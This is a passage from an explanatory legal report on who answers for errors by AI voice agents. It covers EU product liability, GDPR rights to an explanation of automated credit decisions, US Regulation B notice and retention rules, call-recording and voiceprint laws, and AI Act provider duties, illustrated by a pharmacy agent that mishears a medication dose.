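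| Stage | Countries |
|---|---|
| Complete | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft legislation | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

If a member state misses the deadline, patients generally can't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. Courts would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the Directive as far as they could.

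The outcome may also vary among countries that meet the deadline. Proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumptions easier to obtain, although the Directive doesn't expressly allow countries to change that threshold. Most countries let a manufacturer avoid liability if scientific knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, but Finland excludes this defense. Even where the defense is available, a vendor that had already warned customers about misheard numbers would have trouble using it.

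### Explaining automated decisions and credit refusals

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people rights over decisions that a machine makes alone and that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, including the right to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice read these rules broadly in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

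The Court of Justice of the EU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarizes a ruling on what the explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of a score from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court ruled that the company responsible for the data must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

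If the company claims the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't automatically deny access because of trade secrets.

A lender that let a speech-to-speech model decide on credit directly would find this standard demanding. The model's input would include the applicant's accent and tone as well as the stated income. With only a transcript, the lender couldn't show that the accent had played no part. It could replay the application with a different income or voice, much as the Court suggests, but varying the voice would give only an estimate of its influence. The lender could avoid most of this problem by using the voice model only to fill in a form, having the applicant confirm it, and scoring the confirmed answers with a separate model.

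The pharmacy's cancellation may or may not count as an automated decision. Losing medicine can significantly affect a patient, but the pharmacy could say that its agent was only carrying out what it took to be the patient's instruction. Either way, the patient can request a copy of the personal data the pharmacy holds about them, including any recording.

The patient can also ask the pharmacy to correct inaccurate data, such as the log line with the two doses swapped. The pharmacy should add a correction and keep the original line, because a backend may have acted on it.

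In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit or to tell applicants that they can request them. Lenders normally must notify applicants within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The reasons must be the main ones the lender actually used, and saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't specific enough. The lender doesn't have to explain how each factor affected the result.

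The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2022 that using a complex algorithm doesn't excuse a lender from this duty. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, but that didn't remove the duty, which comes from the statute and the regulation.

Suppose a lender's agent hears an income of fifty thousand dollars as fifteen thousand. The notice could accurately give "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" as the reason, because the lender did rely on income. The notice doesn't have to state the income figure, so the applicant might never learn of the mishearing.

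Regulation B also requires lenders to keep, for 25 months after notifying a consumer applicant, the written or recorded information they used to evaluate the application. If the model evaluated the application directly from audio, there is a good argument that this requirement covers the audio. A lender that kept only the side transcript, which the model never used, would have deleted the audio on which the evaluation was based.

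### Keeping the audio or deleting it

Audio is the best evidence of what a caller said, but it can reveal the caller's health, accent, emotional state and household. Under the GDPR, a business must collect no more personal data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. The AI Act's logging duties don't displace those rules, because the Act, as amended in 2026, leaves the GDPR and the rules on confidential communications intact.

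European privacy law makes some allowances for evidence. A business can refuse to erase data that it needs to bring or defend a legal claim. A patient who needs a recording for a claim can ask the pharmacy to preserve it even if the pharmacy no longer needs it. The EU's rules on electronic communications generally require consent to record a call, but they allow legally authorized recording in the course of lawful business practice to provide evidence of a commercial transaction, and national laws set the details.

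In the United States, the rules for recording calls vary by state. Federal law generally allows recording if one party to the call consents, while California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call. What a vendor is able to do with the calls may also matter. In *Ambriz v. Google*, a federal court in California declined in 2025 to dismiss claims that Google had unlawfully listened to customer service calls through its AI software. At that stage, the court found it enough to allege that Google was able to use the calls for its own purposes.

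Illinois biometric law separately requires notice and a written release before a company collects a voiceprint. The company must destroy the voiceprint once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. A recording isn't automatically a voiceprint, but it is unclear whether the detailed numerical representations that some models make from voices count as voiceprints. Under the GDPR, a voice recording gets the special protection for biometric data only when a company processes it by technical means to uniquely identify someone. What a patient says about their health has special protection even when the recording doesn't count as biometric data.

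One compromise is to delete most recordings quickly but keep those that led to an important action or a complaint. The deletion date should allow for how long people take to notice a mistake. A patient who receives tablets once a month might discover the cancellation only after 30 days, just as a recording stored by OpenAI expires.

The pharmacy could also keep only the part of the call around the cancellation. That would protect the rest of the conversation but could remove an earlier remark that influenced the agent. Encryption would limit access without changing the evidence, particularly if two people had to approve opening a recording. The pharmacy should avoid making voiceprints, since it doesn't need one to find out whether the patient said "fifteen".

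Disguising the voice protects privacy better but destroys more evidence. An altered recording might preserve the words but lose the accent that caused the error. A digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone edits the recording, can help prove that a surviving copy is authentic. It wouldn't have helped with the medical scribe whose vendor erased the original audio, because a fingerprint can't recover a deleted recording.

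### Who has to answer

The patient will normally complain to the pharmacy, which holds the call records and deals with the patient directly. The pharmacy will usually also be responsible for the patient's data under the GDPR, with the voice vendor processing it on the pharmacy's behalf. But the vendor holds the weights and knows how it trained the model, so the pharmacy often can't fully investigate the error it has to explain.

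The AI Act deals with part of this problem for high-risk systems. A business that builds such a system on a rented model and puts it into use under its own name becomes the provider. Article 25 requires the provider to have a written agreement with the model's supplier covering the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The Omnibus added fines for breaching this duty but also postponed Article 25.

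A business can also become a provider by changing what a system is for, perhaps by instructing a general voice agent to detect callers' emotions. The original provider then has to share technical documentation and known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly specifying, for example in its terms, that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer who ignored that restriction could be left with the provider's duties and little help in meeting them.

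The EU's AI Office has stronger powers over some systems. It can order a company to give access to a system, explain it and retain relevant data. It has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, probably including ChatGPT's voice feature. If the pharmacy built its own agent on OpenAI's model, a national authority would normally be responsible instead.

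Product liability divides responsibility differently. If the pharmacy developed the agent for its own use, it may count as the manufacturer, and the model's developer may be liable as the maker of a defective component. When both are liable for the same harm, the patient can recover the full amount from either. If the pharmacy bought a finished agent, liability under the Directive would fall mainly on the agent's manufacturer, and the patient's claim against the pharmacy would rest on contract or negligence law. In 2025 the Commission dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier to obtain evidence about AI in fault-based claims.

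A presumption that helps the patient doesn't settle which company ultimately pays. If the pharmacy compensates the patient and then seeks a contribution from the model's developer, the two companies have to establish whether the error came from the model mishearing the dose or from the pharmacy's own software or instructions. Reed Smith advises businesses to make sure their contracts entitle them to the information they may need to defend a claim. For a voice agent, the contract could require the vendor to identify the model behind each transcript, give notice before changing or retiring a model, and run agreed tests on a disputed recording while the original version still exists.
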